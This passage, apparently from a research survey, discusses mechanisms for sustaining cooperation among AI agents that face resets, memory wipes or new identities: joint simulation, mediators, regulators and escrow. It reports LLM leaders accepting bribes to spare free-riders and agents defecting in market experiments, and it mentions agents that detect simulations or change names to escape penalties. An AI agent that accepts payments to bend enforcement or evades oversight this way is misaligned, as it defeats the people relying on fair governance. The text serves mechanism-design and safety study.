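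Xiong and colleagues flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers as probable members of coordinated groups, depending on the blockchain. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would have left 16 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum, and 78 and 87 per cent on the other two blockchains, with no ratings. The standard tells users to choose which reviewers to trust, but the systems that were supposed to help them choose did not yet exist. On these blockchains, no one had launched the registry for independent checks either.

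Two other designs rely less on ratings. *AgentValve* (2026) caps the influence of fake identities by treating trust as a limited flow, as some Sybil-resistant systems do. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for holding payments in escrow. The client pays in advance, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator releases the money or returns it. An agent that cheats therefore goes unpaid whatever name it uses, provided the evaluator is honest and can recognise bad work.

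### Simulating the encounter before it happens

Agents might not need a record of the past if they could observe how they are about to behave. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a device that has the agents' code and can run them in a simulation of the game they are about to play.

With probability 1 − *p*, the device lets A and B move immediately. With probability *p*, it first simulates the whole situation, including the device itself, so the simulated agents may watch a simulation of their own, and so on. The innermost pair moves first. The pair one level up sees the result and then moves, and this repeats up to the real agents. They move last, after seeing every result, and only their moves earn points.

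Suppose the agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates unless an earlier simulation contains a defection. Agent A has seen only cooperation and is considering whether to defect, but it cannot tell whether it is real or simulated.

- With probability 1 − *p*, A is real. Defecting earns it 3 points instead of 2.
- With probability *p*, A is in a simulation. Every pair above will see its defection and defect too, so the real A will earn 1 point instead of 2.

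If A cares only about the real result, by defecting it gains one point with probability 1 − *p* and loses one with probability *p*. Cooperating is at least as good if *p* ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for the continuation probability in a repeated game between two agents that never forget. Kovarik and colleagues proved that this equivalence holds for any game and any number of players. The device runs one simulation on average at *p* = 1/2 and 99 at *p* = 0.99.

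A single simulation without further simulations inside it would not sustain cooperation. Agents that had seen its result would know they were real, and both would defect. A known maximum number of simulations also fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because backward induction applies just as it does when agents know which round is the last.

The device creates a new history for each encounter, so the agents need no memories, names or ratings. It deters defection in the present encounter but does not punish what an agent did in earlier real ones. An operator could defeat it by replacing the agent between the simulation and the real move.

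The method also requires that everyone trust the device and that the agents be unable to distinguish its simulations from reality. Kovarik and colleagues consider this achievable in simple cases. For example, Alice and Bob could each give a trusted third party a short program that decides how much to donate to a charity based on the other's simulated donations. If the agents had to pay from real bank accounts, the third party would have to simulate the banking systems convincingly, and a capable agent might find a way to check whether it was in a simulation.

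The folk theorem also applies, so the device allows constant defection and unfair deals too. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use the device only if they all gain from it, but they have not tested their theory on language models.

### A market with eight sets of rules

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested several institutions in a larger setting. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 point to produce and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. In any trade, an agent could take the other's goods without delivering its own. All the agents could talk and remembered how their partners had behaved.

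Each market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added scripted agents that always defected: four in round 51, four in round 101 and eight in round 151. The table shows the honest agents' average earnings.

| Rules added to conversation | Rounds 1–50, no scripted defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 scripted defectors | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that completes trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
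| Freedom to drop and choose partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Central regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Voluntary sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

In the market with voluntary sanctions, an agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from another. This market earned 40 per cent less than the one with conversation alone, even before the scripted defectors arrived. Ng and Shen blame the poor result on second-order free-riding, in which agents leave the punishing to others. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as the one with conversation alone. The agents may have wasted points on punishment, or the option to punish may have disrupted trade in some other way.

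The central regulator was a program with fixed rules. When it detected signs such as frequent defection or low production, it applied a version of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' escalating penalties, which were warnings, fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, and suspension. As defectors arrived, earnings stayed level under the regulator but fell by 11 per cent in the market with conversation alone. The regulator also produced the most equal earnings. But if new names were free, an agent could escape the fines and suspension by changing its name after every warning.

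When both sides delegated a trade to the mediator, neither could defect. Agents used it for 58 per cent of trades, and nobody defected in the rest. Contracts did worse than no added rules, even though they were the best mechanism in Tewolde and colleagues' games. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with conversation alone. They had to propose, sign and carry out a separate contract for each deal, and they broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due. The market also worked fairly well without contracts, so contracts had less to add.

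Ng and Shen ran each market only once. In later runs with the mediator, they replaced the scripted defectors with language models instructed to do harm. The first version of the instructions raised honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent, and the most harmful version lowered them by 13 per cent. The regulator's 7 per cent lead over conversation alone could therefore easily be chance. The gap between the regulator and voluntary sanctions is much larger, but it also needs to be replicated.

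Unknown defectors entering these markets resemble offenders returning under new names. However, no agent in the markets lost its memory or changed its name, and no newcomer replaced an honest agent.

### Leaders who take payments

Unlike a regulator that follows fixed rules, a language model with discretion might be swayed by a bribe. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 public goods games in which one of five agents, the leader, could fine the others. Each agent received 10 points per round for 15 rounds. In some versions, the other agents could offer the leader a payment with a private note, and the leader could accept it and still fine them.

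All the agents in a game ran on either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, and all were told to maximise their own payoff. Some leaders were also told to maximise the group's earnings, and some to put the group first if the two aims conflicted.

GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free-riders who offered them a payment much less than those who didn't. Leaders who had only their own payoff to consider fined free-riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered nothing and 1.8 if they offered a payment. For leaders who were supposed to put the group first, the averages were 2.3 and 0.7 points. Members chose whether to offer a payment, so the comparison does not fully isolate its effect. But at every other contribution level, leaders were also more lenient towards members who offered one.

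Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered payments, and their leaders were generally not lenient with those who did. The problem in these groups was excessive punishment, which destroyed part of the gains from cooperation.

The researchers also replaced one member with a scripted free-rider that offered the leader 1 point every round. In some of these games, everyone could see past contributions, offers and fines. The table shows the group's average earnings per round. A group that neither contributed nor paid fines would have earned 50, and a fully cooperative group would have earned 125.

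| Model and leader's aim | No payments possible | Payments possible | Paying free-rider, no public record | Paying free-rider, public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own payoff | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own and group | 84.8 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own payoff | 83.3 | 73.7 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
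| Claude Haiku 5.5, own and group | 75.1 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

A public record made things worse in all six rows when the paying free-rider was present, although the difference in the third row could be chance. With GPT-5.6 Luna, members could see that paying the leader worked, and they contributed less to the group and offered the leader more. With Claude Haiku 5.5, seeing someone free-ride may have been enough to discourage the others. Without a scripted free-rider, the record had mixed effects, and it raised earnings by 9 per cent in Claude Haiku 5.5 groups whose leader put the group first.

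Every group in Baltaji and Varshney's study had a leader, so the study measures how central punishment goes wrong but not how much it helps. They also kept the same leader for all 15 rounds. Replacing a corrupt leader with a fresh instance of the same model would probably not help much, because each game had a new instance as leader and the leniency kept returning. Under a fixed public rule, like the one a mediator follows, members would have nobody to pay.

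### Which designs withstand which resets

The table below also includes four designs from earlier sections: dues from newcomers, deposits, software that blocks forbidden acts, and training that counts rewards in later episodes. A design "holds" if an agent, or its operator, still has reason to comply when it expects the reset. "Tested" means an experiment included the reset. "Derived" means the answer follows from a formal model or from how the design works, under the condition stated. "Conjectured" means the answer is extrapolated from experiments without that reset. Only four of the 55 cells are tested, three of them in experiments with people.

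| Design | Episode reset | Respawn | Replacement | Memory wipe or fresh instance | New identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | Weakens near a known end (tested, people) | Holds if others recognise the agent (derived) | Weakens before a known departure (tested, people) | Weakens and may cause feuds (conjectured) | Fails if strangers are trusted (derived) |
| Ratings tied to a name | Hold if the log survives (derived) | Hold (derived) | Fail if the successor has a new name (derived) | Hold if the agent can read them (conjectured) | Weaken (tested, people) |
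| Record tied to the operator | Holds if the log survives (derived) | Holds (derived) | Holds if the operator bears the loss (derived) | Holds if the operator bears the loss (derived) | Holds if the link is secure (derived) |
| Dues from newcomers | No help (derived) | No help (derived) | Burden honest successors too (derived) | No help (derived) | Hold if high enough (derived) |
| Deposits | Hold if the forfeit survives (derived) | Hold (derived) | Hold if the operator paid (derived) | Hold if the prompt states the risk (conjectured) | Hold if large enough (derived) |
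| Mediators | Hold (derived) | Hold (derived) | Hold if the successor delegates (derived) | Hold if the prompt gives the rule (conjectured) | Hold (derived) |
| Enforced contracts | Hold if payment comes first (derived) | Hold (derived) | Hold if payment comes first (derived) | Hold if the prompt gives the terms (conjectured) | Hold if payment comes first (derived) |
| Central fines | Hold if the fine comes first (derived) | Hold if the regulator recognises the agent (derived) | Fail if only the successor pays (derived) | Hold if the prompt states them (conjectured) | Fail if warnings start again (derived) |
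| Software that blocks forbidden acts | Holds for those acts (derived) | Holds for those acts (derived) | Holds for those acts (derived) | Holds for those acts (derived) | Holds for those acts (derived) |
| Joint simulation | Holds (derived) | Holds (derived) | Fails if the swap follows the simulation (derived) | Holds (derived) | Holds (derived) |
| Training that counts later episodes | Can hold between two agents (tested) | Can hold (conjectured) | Fails unless the successor has the same habits (derived) | Holds as a habit in the weights (derived) | Holds only as a habit (conjectured) |
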